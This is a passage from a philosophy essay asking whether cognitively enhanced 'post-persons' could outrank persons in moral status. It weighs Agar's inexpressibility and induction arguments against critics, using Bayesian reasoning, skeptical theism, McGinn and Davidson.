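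But Mill's examples support only a limited conclusion, because he chose cases in which the inconceivable thing turned out to be real. A fair test would also count the cases in which it didn't. People find it inconceivable that a surface could be red and green all over, or that someone could be older than her own mother, and nobody expects to change their mind about these. The people who rejected the antipodes could also describe what they were rejecting, people standing on the far side of a round earth, and they found it absurd. Their case is more like that of the dictionary reader, whose powers we can describe without seeing how they could raise her status, than that of an undescribed capacity, where there is nothing yet to find absurd.

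People came to accept that gravity acts at a distance because the theory predicted the movements of the planets. Being told that their imaginations were limited would not, by itself, have given them a reason to accept it. Nobody has yet offered comparable evidence for post-persons.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, gave Mill's complaint its best-known modern form in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), where he accused philosophers of mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. In an essay on artificial intelligence, he adds a reason why intelligent people make this mistake. He says Hobbes and Leibniz would never have bothered to ask what a machine with a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second could or couldn't do. They had the concept of a gear, and the idea wasn't contradictory, but they had no way to take it seriously. Dennett thinks philosophers'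 sense of what is silly limits where they look as much as logic does.

This may also explain why nobody has described a status-raising capacity. Perhaps we could describe one, but the people able to do so dismissed the idea as science fiction. Unlike the limits reply, this explanation doesn't suppose that the capacity is too difficult for us to describe. It also suggests a remedy, which is to look harder.

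### A probabilistic test

The examples so far suggest that failing to describe something is good evidence against it in some situations and nearly worthless as evidence in others. We can use probability theory to distinguish these situations. Let *E* be the claim that a status-raising capacity is possible, and *F* the fact that long inquiry has described none. *F* is evidence against *E* only if *F* is more likely when *E* is false than when *E* is true.

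Bayes' rule says how far *F* should change our confidence:

P(*E* given *F*) = P(*F* given *E*) × P(*E*) ÷ [P(*F* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*F* given not-*E*) × P(not-*E*)]

Suppose that before considering the failure, we think *E* is as likely as not, so P(*E*) = 0.5. If no such capacity is possible, nobody could correctly describe one, so P(*F* given not-*E*) = 1. The probability of *E* given the failure then depends on how likely we would be to fail if such a capacity were possible. If we think inquiry would probably have found it by now, we might set P(*F* given *E*) at 0.2. The result is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17, so the failure is strong evidence against the capacity. If we set it at 0.9, because we would probably have failed anyway, the result is about 0.47, barely lower than where we started. If we were certain to fail either way, the result stays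 at 0.5 and the failure is not evidence against the capacity.

The starting point matters too, as these results for three different priors show.

| P(*F* given *E*) | Result from a prior of 0.1 | From 0.5 | From 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

None of the resulting probabilities is higher than its prior, so even a completely successful limits reply only returns us to what we thought before we considered the failure to imagine.

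Treating *E* as a single claim also hides the difference between capacities that human beings could describe, given time, and capacities that no human being could ever describe. Suppose, for simplicity, that at most one of these is possible and that each starts with a probability of 0.25, which leaves 0.5 for there being no such capacity. Suppose also that inquiry would have missed a describable capacity only 20% of the time. The probability of *F* was then 0.5 + 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.8. Given *F*, the probability of a describable capacity falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the probability of an indescribable one rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. The total for *E* falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

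So the failure is evidence against status-raising capacities only for someone who expects to find an example of one. This may irritate the doubter, because the believer seems able to escape any amount of failure by moving to capacities that we could never describe. But the hypothesis that such indescribable capacities exist is more specific than the hypothesis that some status-raising capacity exists, so it can't be more probable. In the example, the indescribable capacities had to share the original probability of 0.5 with the describable ones.

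### Where would the numbers come from?

The figures above are only illustrations. To choose a realistic value for P(*F* given *E*), we would want to know how many people have looked, how hard they looked, and whether they were good at this kind of work. The search for a threshold above persons, under that description, is recent, and few philosophers have taken part. We would also want to know whether they would have recognised a correct answer. A philosopher might describe the right capacity but set it aside because she couldn't see its moral importance, which would count as a failure even though her description was correct.

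A record of similar searches would help most. If philosophers usually found what they were looking for within a few decades when it existed, then P(*F* given *E*) should be low. We have no such record for moral status. The last success would be the discovery that practical reason, or something like it, gives persons a higher moral status than animals, and philosophers still disagree about that. The history of science has more examples. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has emphasised that some scientific theories had not occurred to anyone when scientists judged the alternatives.

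The value of P(*F* given not-*E*) is also uncertain. It is 1 only if *F* means that nobody has given a correct description. If *F* means that nobody has given a description that other philosophers accept, the probability might be lower, because philosophers sometimes accept mistaken accounts. Suppose there was a 10% chance that they would have accepted a mistaken account by now if no real capacity was possible. P(*F* given not-*E*) would then be 0.9, and if P(*F* given *E*) were also 0.9, the failure would not be evidence for or against *E*.

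Some philosophers would object to using probabilities here at all. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If *E* is necessarily true or necessarily false, as a basic moral principle would be, then a perfect reasoner might be certain which it is, and a probability of 0.5 describes only our ignorance. The usual response is to accept this and point out that mathematicians can reasonably be more confident in one unproved conjecture than in another. Ian Hacking argued in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that a theory of probability for actual people should allow for such uncertainty.

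P(*F* given *E*) is harder to interpret if *E* is impossible. We would have to ask how well philosophers would have done if a necessary falsehood had been true, and that question may have no answer. The prior is also open to dispute. Someone might choose 0.5 because there are two options, but the same reasoning gives *E* a prior of two thirds if we list three: no further level of status, one further level, and more than one. Van Inwagen would presumably refuse to choose a number, because he thinks we can't have reasonable beliefs about remote possibilities.

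I would not put much weight on any particular result, because the figures are less secure than the comparison behind the calculation. Anyone who offers the failure as evidence should give some reason to think that we would probably have succeeded if there had been something to find.

### Unknown goods and unknown capacities

Philosophers of religion have argued about this comparison for decades. In 1979, William Rowe asked readers to imagine a fawn that dies slowly and in agony after a forest fire. We can't think of any good that would justify God in allowing this, and Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one. The failure-of-imagination objection makes the same move from "we see none" to "there is none" if we take it to show that a higher status is unlikely.

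Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 with a condition on arguments of this kind. We can say there appears to be no such good only if it is reasonable to believe that its existence would probably make a difference we could notice. If I look around a kitchen and see no elephant, I can say there appears to be none, because I would have seen one, but I can't say the same about bacteria. Wykstra thought the goods God has in view would be more like the bacteria, and that we should expect to understand God's purposes about as well as a month-old baby understands why its parents allow it to suffer some pain.

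Wykstra's condition is stricter than the Bayesian test. It requires that we would *probably* have noticed a difference, so P(*F* given *E*) must be below one half. The Bayesian test requires only that *F* be less likely given *E* than given not-*E*. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 1, Wykstra's condition is not met, so we cannot say that there appears to be no status-raising capacity, but the failure still lowers our confidence in *E* a little, from 0.5 to 0.47. A doubter can therefore accept Wykstra's condition and still claim that a long failure is some evidence.

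Rowe answered that Wykstra had added something to the claim that God exists, which doesn't by itself imply that the goods that justify suffering are hidden from us. Similarly, the claim that a status-raising capacity is possible doesn't imply that we couldn't describe it. Agar tries to supply the missing step by arguing that beings who lack a cognitive capacity should expect trouble with criteria based on it. If he is wrong about that, the comparison with the baby doesn't support the case for post-persons.

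Michael Bergmann's version, in *Skeptical Theism and Rowe's New Evidential Argument from Evil* (2001), is that we have no good reason to think the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods. He doesn't claim that they are unrepresentative, and his argument doesn't depend on comparing our minds with God's. He thinks we are like someone who has a sample but no idea how it was chosen, and who therefore can't use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

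The corresponding doubt about capacities seems fair. The capacities we know best belong to humans and other animals on one planet, and evolution selected them because they helped with survival and reproduction. We can't assume they are representative of the capacities a mind could have. If none of them would raise a person's status, it doesn't follow that no others would. But Bergmann's doubt doesn't help us estimate how many others would, and there might be none.

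A common objection to Bergmann is that his doubt extends to all moral judgement. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that if unknown goods might justify God in allowing a terrible crime, they might also justify us in not preventing it. Someone who could easily stop an assault would then have to admit that, for all she knows, it would be better to let it continue. Bergmann and Michael Rea replied in 2005 that we can still decide how to act by considering the reasons we know about. They add that believers may have other guidance, such as divine commands.

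Doubt about unknown capacities seems less likely than doubt about unknown goods to spread to our other moral judgments, at least while the capacities remain unrealised. Unknown goods could be relevant to whether I should stop an assault today, but the possibility of a mind with some unknown capacity is not, because the victim and the attacker are both persons and no such mind is involved. We can therefore be quite sure how to treat one another even if we are quite unsure whether anything could rank above persons.

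Stated carelessly, the doubt could still apply to existing beings. Bats navigate by echolocation, and nobody thinks this gives them a higher status than ours. If we can never trust our judgement that a capacity lacks moral importance, we can't trust it about echolocation either, and for all we know we should be sacrificing people to save bats. The natural way for a believer in post-persons to avoid this conclusion is to say that we may trust our judgement about a capacity when we know what it is, and suspend judgement only when we don't. But then we should also trust our judgement about the dictionary reader. The believer can keep the doubt for undescribed capacities, but can no longer appeal to describable ones that seem not to raise anyone's status.

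### How children and hurried adults judge what is possible

Psychologists have studied people who treat a failure of imagination as proof that something can't happen. In *Improbable or impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children between the ages of four and eight, and 16 adults, whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. Some events were impossible, such as eating lightning for dinner, and others were merely improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Children of all ages agreed with the adults that the impossible events couldn't happen, but they often said the same of the improbable events, which the adults thought were possible. In three further experiments that asked the questions in different ways, the youngest children still made this mistake.

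Shtulman and Carey propose that young children try to imagine circumstances in which the event would happen, fail, and take their failure as evidence that there are none. An adult can think of an escaped pet or a house near a swamp. The children's inference fits Murphy's looser account of inconceivability, and it led them to wrong answers about events they could easily understand.

The experiment doesn't show that philosophers who doubt post-persons are making the children's mistake. We know the children were wrong because adults know that an alligator could get into a house, but nobody has comparable knowledge about post-persons. The children also answered quickly and alone, whereas philosophers have years to think and colleagues to correct them. And Buchanan doesn't make the children's inference, because he doesn't conclude that post-persons are impossible. The experiment does show that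 inferring impossibility from a failure to imagine something comes naturally to people and can fail badly. This is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who makes the inference without saying why we should have expected to be able to imagine the thing if it were possible.

Adults make a related mistake when they have to hurry. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman gave adults short descriptions of someone with a problem and asked whether various actions were possible for that person. Some actions were ordinary, some were immoral or irrational, and some would break the laws of nature. Some participants had to answer within about a second and a half, while others had to reflect first. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible. People can steal or waste their money,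 and the participants who had time to reflect generally recognised this.

Considered philosophical judgements are closer to the answers that people gave after reflection, so the main effect shouldn't worry philosophers much. But it might still influence them less directly. If we tend at first to leave out options that strike us as wrong, a thinker who finds it repugnant that some beings might count for more than her children may not look very hard for a capacity that would make it true. Reflection helps her judge an option fairly once she has it in mind, but it may not help her think of it. Phillips and Cushman gave their participants the options and asked only for a judgement, so we can't learn from their experiment how often this happens.

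## Could our own limits hide a higher capacity from us?

Anyone who wants to discount our failure to describe a status-raising capacity needs a reason to think that we would have failed even if one were possible. Agar offers such a reason. He calls our trouble in describing a status above personhood the *inexpressibility problem*, and he thinks it is what we should expect if that status rests on a cognitive capacity. His argument goes roughly like this, though the numbering isn't his:

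1. A being's moral status rests on a cognitive capacity. Persons, for example, have theirs because they are capable of practical reason.
2. Anyone who properly understands such a capacity can exercise it, however badly.
3. So a being that can't exercise the capacity doesn't properly understand it, and can't adequately describe a criterion based on it.
4. Ordinary persons can't exercise the capacity that would make someone a post-person.
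5. So ordinary persons can't adequately describe the criterion for being a post-person.

Step 2 sets a low bar for exercising a capacity. Someone whose attempts to reason like a post-person were slow and full of errors would still qualify, and post-persons would have to accept her as a rather dull equal. Agar (2013) applies the idea to mice in *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, a reply to his critics. If a mouse understood practical reasons well enough to see why persons rank above it, it could reason as persons do and would therefore be a person. A being of lower status might notice that creatures like itself suffer more often than others, but it wouldn't understand what justified the difference.

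His other illustration is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic. Someone can confidently repeat that arithmetic is incomplete without understanding Gödel's proof. To test whether she understands it, we would give her pencil and paper and see whether she could produce the key steps.

Agar concedes that we would also be clueless if post-persons were impossible. If no capacity could raise a being's moral status above that of persons, there would be none for us to describe, whatever our cognitive limits.

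He is less consistent about how strong the barrier is. In his original article he says that beings who don't meet a cognitive criterion are "typically" unable to understand it properly, but in the reply he says that we are "necessarily clueless". An unusually gifted person might get past a barrier that is only typical, and a long record of failure would still be some evidence that there is nothing to describe. If the barrier is necessary, that record is no evidence at all, but every human description must be wrong or inadequate. *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012) responds to DeGrazia, who had tried to describe an enhancement in a way that made clear why its recipients would have stronger moral claims than we do. If the barrier is necessary, no such attempt could fully succeed.

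### Describing a capacity without having it

"Properly understands" in step 2 could mean being able to describe what a capacity enables a being to do, seeing why having it matters morally, or being able to exercise it ourselves. People often manage one of these without the others.

Biologists can describe echolocation in detail. A bat calls and listens for the echo. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from something about 1.7 metres away (343 × 0.01 ÷ 2). Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, so echolocation isn't entirely beyond us, but biologists don't need this skill to explain how it works. They can also see why echolocation matters to the bat, which might starve without it.

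The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby saw no colours at all. Without seeing colours, a scientist in his position can still find out which wavelengths other people can tell apart, predict which they will confuse, and understand why it would be wrong to destroy a painter's colour vision.

Agar could reply that these are perceptual capacities and his claim is about cognitive ones. But mathematicians can also define cognitive capacities that nobody has. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. We can still say exactly what a mind with this capacity could do, and even why we would envy it. Suppose we wrote a program that checks the even numbers one by one and stops if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. That mind could settle the conjecture by telling us whether our program would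 ever stop.

Buchanan asked only what a being would have to be able to do, so we can answer his question by describing what this mind would get right, even though we have no idea how it would think. Agar himself allows that we can imagine the dictionary reader, although none of us could match her. So step 2 is false of cognitive capacities in general, unless "properly understands" means much more than being able to describe them.

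The Gödel case illustrates the more demanding meaning. Roughly, the theorem is that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted. Plenty of people who couldn't reproduce the proof can state this and explain why it disappointed mathematicians who had hoped for a complete set of axioms. Agar is right that these people don't understand the proof, but Buchanan is asking for something more like a statement of the theorem.

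The mouse is a poor test of step 2 for a different reason. It can't describe practical reason, but it has no language, so it can't describe its own excellent sense of smell either. We would learn more from a being that could describe many capacities it lacked but couldn't understand practical reason. Such a being is hard to find, perhaps because any being that can give such descriptions is already a person.

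### Is practical reason different?

Step 2 is more plausible for practical reason than for echolocation, because practical reason partly consists in understanding something. If you explain to me why I should keep an inconvenient promise, and I follow the explanation, I have done a little practical reasoning. Someone with no ability to respond to reasons of a certain kind seemingly couldn't grasp their force. If post-persons respond to reasons that we can't grasp, we can't understand how those reasons count for or against an action.

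But Buchanan's criterion for being a person, the ability to give and act on reasons, doesn't mention any particular reasons, so someone can understand it without following every reason anyone has ever given. We could try to write a similar criterion for post-persons, such as the ability to weigh more reasons at once than any human could keep in mind. But this seems to describe a very good practical reasoner, and we don't see why she should have a higher status.

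Agar could say that we don't see the moral importance of her ability because we have described it only from the outside. We know that she weighs more reasons, but not what they are or what she appreciates by weighing them. This is a better use of his argument than his own, because it explains why we can't see a capacity's moral importance rather than why we can't describe the capacity. It could also apply to the dictionary reader, since we can picture her turning the pages but have no idea what her speed and memory would let her understand about how to live.

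This explanation also lets believers in post-persons avoid the absurd conclusion that bats might outrank us. Echolocation isn't a way of grasping reasons, so failing to grasp certain reasons wouldn't prevent us from judging its importance. But the explanation assumes that a being can see that a capacity matters morally only if it grasps the reasons involved in that capacity, and we know of exceptions. People born without the ability to feel pain, for example, can learn why it is wrong to hurt others. A defender would have to show that we couldn't learn in a similar way why a higher form of practical reason matters.

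Suppose a post-person explained her criterion until we properly understood it. By step 2, we could then reason as she does, so we would be post-persons ourselves. If ordinary teaching could do this, most of us might already be capable of joining the higher group. Agar therefore needs limits that no amount of teaching could overcome.

### Could some thoughts be permanently beyond us?

McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, argues that human minds probably have limits of this sort. He calls a question a *problem* for a creature if the creature could in principle answer it, and a *mystery* if the subject is equally natural but the answer is beyond the creature's capacities. So another species might easily answer questions that we never could, and be unable to answer some that we find easy. McGinn expects such limits because our minds, like our bodies, are products of evolution, and nothing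 guarantees that an evolved mind can understand everything.

He illustrates this with a race of intelligent beings who can't form the idea of gaps inside an object. They wonder how things can be compressed or divided. Suppose the answer is simply that objects consist of small parts with space between them. These beings can't think of that answer, so a fairly elementary piece of physics looks to them like a deep philosophical puzzle.

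McGinn also distinguishes *closure*, where a creature can never answer a question, from *bias*, where its mental faculties are poorly suited to answering one. A creature may overcome a bias by using some other faculty, as we might learn, with great effort, a language that our natural talent for language doesn't fit. So great difficulty is weak evidence of closure. If we are only biased against understanding post-persons, describing them will take a long time.

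His parable also differs from our situation. His imaginary beings can squeeze a sponge, so they know that there is something they can't explain, whereas we have no comparable observation that a higher moral status would explain. McGinn also separates ethical questions from mysteries. He calls them *issues*, about which creatures may disagree and which no scientific theory is suited to answer. Someone could still say that the nature of an unrealised capacity is a mystery and only its moral importance is an issue, but this goes beyond McGinn's view. He also asks for philosophical respect for his hypothesis rather than belief in it.

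Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, applies a similar thought to moral status, and cites McGinn. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and some future being might surpass us as much as we surpass sea turtles. Suppose a turtle counts morally because it has a property X, such as feeling pleasure and pain, and humans count for more because they have both X and Y, such as being able to consider and follow ethical norms. A superhuman being might have a further property Z that we can't conceive of. Someone who thinks only one property matters can reject this. But Schwitzgebel argues that pluralists, who think moral standing comes from more than one good feature, have no clear reason to think humans have all of them.

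This is a fair challenge to the pluralist, and it doesn't depend on step 2. It assumes only that our minds are limited and that our list of valuable features may be incomplete. But the missing features might only make a being's life better, or matter for some other reason, without adding to its status. Schwitzgebel claims only that he isn't sure such a property is impossible in principle.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues against the view that whatever exists must be something that beings like us could conceive of. According to Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand many of the things we can. He then imagines people who stand to us as we stand to the first group. It seems arrogant to deny that such people might understand truths that we never could.

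Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison than mice because they can speak, ask questions and describe things. They make permanent limits on understanding quite believable. But the comparison doesn't help to show that these limits would coincide with a difference in moral status. Ordinary nine-year-olds can give and respond to reasons and answer for what they do, at least in simple matters, and most of us think they have the same moral status as adults. So if superior beings differed from us only as much as we differ from Nagel's nine-year-olds, we would have no reason to infer they had a higher status.

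Edward also describes a child who watches two people play chess. One player resigns because her opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child asks how, and the players explain and demonstrate it on the board, but he can't follow, and tests suggest that he never will except in simple positions. He knows the rules and what checkmate is, so he has the concepts he needs, but his mind can't handle the details.

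Edward uses this case to show that a being might have all the concepts it needs to state a truth and still be unable to understand it. The case also bears on step 3 of Agar's argument. The child can say that the winning player can force checkmate in four moves, and he knows why that matters in chess. He can't do it himself or understand how she would. If our relation to post-persons were like this, we should be able to say what their capacity is and why it matters, and only the details would escape us.

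### Can we make sense of wholly alien thought?

A defender might say that the child shares too much with the chess players, and that post-persons could have an entirely different way of thinking. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that we can't make sense of such a difference. A *conceptual scheme* is a system of categories through which people organise their experience. Davidson links schemes to languages, so a completely alien scheme would be one whose language we couldn't translate at all.

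He asks what would entitle us to call such a thing a language. His best answer is that it contains sentences that are largely true but that we can't translate. But he objects that we don't understand what truth in a language would be apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test, which says that a theory of truth for a language must give the conditions under which each of its sentences is true, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence into a language we know, so without a translation we would have nothing to put there.

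Someone might try to reach the alien scheme in stages. We might be able to translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, while the Saturnians could translate Plutonian. Davidson answers that we would have to ask how we know that the Saturnians are translating anything. If a Saturnian told us so, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. The same problem would arise if slightly enhanced people passed on reports from greatly enhanced people whose thoughts we could not understand at all.

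Davidson also thinks that we can interpret others only by assuming that they are right about most things, and can recognise disagreement only against a background of agreement. So if we found nothing in common between our reasons and a being's behaviour, we would have no grounds for thinking that it was a superior reasoner, or that it reasoned at all. But Davidson accepts that we can be clear about failures of translation when they are local enough. Anyone who believes in post-persons should therefore suppose that we could understand most of what post-persons said and that only part of it would be beyond us.

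*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates, and uses his own work to construct counterexamples to the claim that there can be no alternative schemes without untranslatable languages. Nagel treats Davidson's position as a form of idealism, because it seems to make reality depend on what we could say. Edward thinks this is unfair. Davidson can allow that superior beings know truths we could never understand, as long as someone could translate those truths into our language. The translation would be like the explanation of the checkmate, which the child hears in words he knows.

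If Edward is right, Davidson's argument leaves room for human limits, but not the kind Agar's name for the problem suggests. The criterion for post-persons might be expressible in English but too complicated for any human to follow. A post-person could write it down, and we could keep the text without ever understanding what it showed.

### Taking a superior mind's word for it

Agar thinks we could learn about higher statuses without understanding them, by deferring to beings who do. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He thinks we should likewise trust sincere beings who are cognitively superior to us in disputes about moral status. If so, we should ask whether they would recognise a higher status instead of whether we can describe one.

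Agar supports this with the philosopher Michael Smith's account of moral truth, on which true moral claims are those that people would accept if they were ideally rational and had ideal information. No real being will ever meet this standard, but enhanced beings would know all the relevant facts that we know, and more, and would make fewer mistakes in reasoning. Agar infers that their conclusions are more likely than ours to be ones that ideally rational and informed people would accept.

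The comparison with mathematics leaves out that mathematicians have earned our trust through results other people can check. Anyone who knows a little algebra can follow the usual argument that 0.999… equals 1: if *x* = 0.999…, then 10*x* = 9.999…, and subtracting *x* gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. Even when we can't follow a proof, we can often test the mathematician's skill on problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find. It is much less clear how we would test whether someone was a better judge of moral status. We might check whether she agreed with us about easy cases, but many people who agree about those disagree about hard ones.

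Wasserman (2013), in *Devoured by our own children*, objects to the idea that experts can eventually work out moral truths by reasoning, as they do mathematical ones. He calls this belief extreme even for a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover. He points out that Smith cites only the gradual consensus on questions that once seemed impossible to settle, such as slavery, democracy, and the rights of workers and women. One can accept this slow and halting progress without thinking that a sufficiently clever being could simply tell us the answers.

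Smith's examples may even point the other way, since in each one people came to reject a ranking of some human beings above others. Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, suggest that better practical reasoning might likewise lead enhanced beings to make moral status more equal, perhaps by giving all sentient beings the protections of persons. This is speculative too. The historical changes mostly corrected false beliefs about people who already had the capacities of persons, so they are weak evidence about beings with a capacity that nobody has yet had. But the suggestion is a reason not to assume that superior minds would agree with Agar. Mihailov and Dragomir also note that Agar's argument assumes moral realism. If moral status were a matter of convention, we could decide whether to grant anyone a higher status.

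Wasserman also doubts that enhanced beings would conclude in good faith that they outrank us. They would have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Agar limits his proposal to sincere beings, but sincere people can still find arguments for their own superiority more convincing than they should.

Agar doesn't recommend deference about everything. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he says that ordinary people can be justified in rejecting the authority of a cognitively enhanced judge who dismissed their deepest commitments, such as love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen. He doesn't contradict himself, because he is writing about what is good for a particular person, which may depend on what she values. But for some people, belief in human equality is also one of their deepest commitments, so Agar would need to explain why the judge has authority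 over that belief and not over the other commitments.

Even if we ought to defer to superior beings, nobody has met them yet, so we can only predict their verdict. Suppose we give a 20% probability to the claim that a higher status is possible, and that superior beings would judge the claim correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it is true. The probability that they would affirm it is then (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26. Our confidence should rise to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69%, if they affirmed it, and fall to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 3%, if they denied it. Until we know their verdict, we have to average these results according to how likely each verdict is, and the average is our original 20%.

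The prediction could raise our confidence only if we had a separate reason to expect a favourable verdict. Agar knows this, and tries to provide one by induction from the levels of status we already recognise. But if that induction is good, it directly supports the existence of a higher status, and the appeal to superior beings adds nothing.

Their actual testimony would be different, though how much it should move us depends on their good faith. Suppose they would affirm a higher status 90% of the time if there were one, and 60% of the time if there weren't, because the conclusion suited them. Hearing them affirm it should then raise our confidence only from 20% to about 27%. We might learn more from a being who denied having a higher status, or from one who told us some other kind of being outranked us both.

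## Do the known levels of moral status point to further ones?

Agar has a separate reason for expecting superior minds to recognise a higher status. We already know of several levels of moral status, and he thinks it unlikely that ours is the highest. If he is right, we can have good reason to believe in a status-raising capacity that we can't describe.

Inferences of this type are common. Ecologists, for example, estimate how many uncaught species live in a forest. Suppose an ecologist's traps catch beetles of 50 species, ten of them once and five of them twice. So many rare species suggest that the traps missed others. A standard way to estimate the minimum number missed is to square the number of species caught once and divide by twice the number caught twice. This gives 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10, so she should expect at least ten or so more species, even though she has no idea what they look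 like.

### From rocks to persons

Agar's argument has roughly these steps, though he doesn't number them:

1. We know of three moral statuses. Rocks have zero moral status, sentient non-persons such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more.
2. All three occur within the range of mental powers that we have observed.
3. Practical reason can improve without limit, so there is a vast range of possible mental powers above ours.
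4. Since the range we have observed contains three statuses, it is unlikely that the vast range above it contains none.
5. So there is probably some degree of improvement that cognitively superior beings would recognise as giving its owner a higher status than persons have.

To support step 3, Agar compares two capacities. Knowledge of English has an upper limit, because nobody could know more than every word and rule that English speakers collectively know. Mathematics has no such limit, since there are almost certainly truths beyond any that humans could discover. He thinks practical reason is more like mathematics, because it doesn't depend on what a community knows and he sees no preset limit on memory, abstraction or logical reasoning.

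Agar calls the argument "moderately strong" and compares it with the case for intelligent life on other planets. We know of only one planet with intelligent life, but scientists think it reasonable to search the billions we haven't observed. He considers his argument stronger because it starts from three observed statuses rather than one observed planet.

### How many levels have we observed?

Mihailov and Dragomir object to counting rocks among the known levels of moral status. Agar counts them because we understand the advice to sacrifice a rock before a person, whereas nobody would know how to sacrifice the concept of roundness. They reply that we understand the advice about rocks only because we can pick rocks up and move them. A rock has no interests, so we can't save it for its own sake. If we rescue jewellery from a fire, it is because the jewellery matters to someone.

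Buchanan's vocabulary supports this objection, since he uses "moral status" to compare beings that have moral standing, and rocks have none. But Agar could restate his argument without calling zero a level. He could say that a difference in mental powers brings a difference in moral importance in two cases, between rocks and sheep and between sheep and persons.

The step from rocks to sheep is still a poor guide to what levels of moral status there might be above ours, because it is the step from having no mind to having one, and no enhancement of a person could repeat it. That leaves only one case, the step from sheep to people, in which beings with greater mental powers outrank others that also count morally.

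Even this case isn't an observation in the way that a beetle in a trap is. Regan wouldn't accept it, because he gives many animals the same status as humans. People have also often believed in more levels than Agar lists. A European in 1700 might have ranked slaves, peasants, nobles and kings in ascending order of moral status. By Agar's standard, that longer list would have supported a stronger induction, even though those levels were mistakes.

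Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, thinks it more probable that philosophers are biased towards features that humans find important than that they have discovered features that matter throughout the universe. If so, we can infer little from our list of levels about what other minds would recognise. Sparrow (2013), in *The perils of post persons*, suggests that higher beings might redraw the category of persons and leave us out. In that case there would be no fourth level, and we would have been wrong about who belonged to the third.

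Someone might answer that our list is suspicious for the opposite reason, because it puts us at the top. Neiders quotes Douglas's remark that it would be a "surprising good fortune for humanity" if the threshold for the highest status lay just below the level of ordinary adults. But suppose, as Buchanan does, that the highest threshold is the ability to give and weigh reasons. Then only beings above it can wonder where it is, so it is no coincidence that we are above it. We might also expect the first beings to wonder about it to be only a little way above it, because their ancestors would have crossed it fairly recently. So if Buchanan is right, our position is roughly what we should expect.

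### Does more room mean more levels?

Mihailov and Dragomir doubt that English is a good example of a limited capacity, because many people know as much vocabulary and grammar as Shakespeare did, but he could do far more with them. They suggest draughts instead, because computers have analysed it so thoroughly that, in principle, nobody could improve on perfect play.

Neiders doubts that practical reason is unlimited. If a perfect practical reasoner is someone who makes the best decision in some area, given a certain set of values, then a doctor choosing a drug for a well-studied condition may already be one. Deciding which of two cities to live in is harder, because more values are involved and we know fewer of the relevant facts. But Neiders thinks it is far from clear that learning more facts would make someone a better *reasoner*, even if it led to better decisions.

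Agar doesn't need an unlimited capacity, since a very large range above ours would be enough. The more serious problem is that a capacity can improve enormously without passing another threshold.

A series can stop even when there is no limit to the materials for continuing it. For example, there are only five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are identical regular polygons with the same number meeting at every corner. Someone who had found the first three or four might expect to go on finding them forever, because there are infinitely many regular polygons. But at least three faces must meet at each corner, and their angles there must add up to less than 360°, or the corner would be flat. Regular hexagons can't be faces because three of their 120° angles already make 360°, and polygons with more sides have even larger angles.

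The series of moral statuses might end because of what gives a being moral status, just as the series of regular solids ends because of what a regular solid is. If accountability to others is the last thing that raises status, a being's practical reason could keep improving forever without raising its status further.

The known levels even suggest that more practical reason is the wrong thing to look for. Sheep have moral status because they can feel, and persons have a higher status because they can reason and answer for what they do. Mihailov and Dragomir, and also Neiders, point out that these capacities differ in kind. If the pattern continued, the next level would depend on another new kind of capacity, as McMahan also suspected, and it would not matter that practical reason could improve without limit. Agar could say that practical reason would eventually improve so much that it became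 a new kind of capacity, but the step from sheep to persons is not an example of this.

Mihailov and Dragomir describe evidence that would support the case for further levels of moral status, though we don't have it. If the cognitive powers of *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of ours, had given it a moral status of its own, and our greater powers of the same sort had given us a higher one, we could predict with more confidence that still greater powers would raise status again.

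The series could also continue in a way that has little to do with intelligence. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, points out that animals can't reason morally, while persons can but don't always act on their conclusions. On his view, post-persons would always act on theirs. The two known levels fit this continuation as well as they fit Agar's.

### Planets and beetles

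Mihailov and Dragomir also argue that Agar's inference isn't inductive. When we predict that the sun will rise tomorrow, we move from past sunrises to another sunrise. Someone who infers that there is intelligent life on other planets likewise moves from one case to further cases of the same kind. But Agar moves from two types of moral status to a third type that nobody has experienced.

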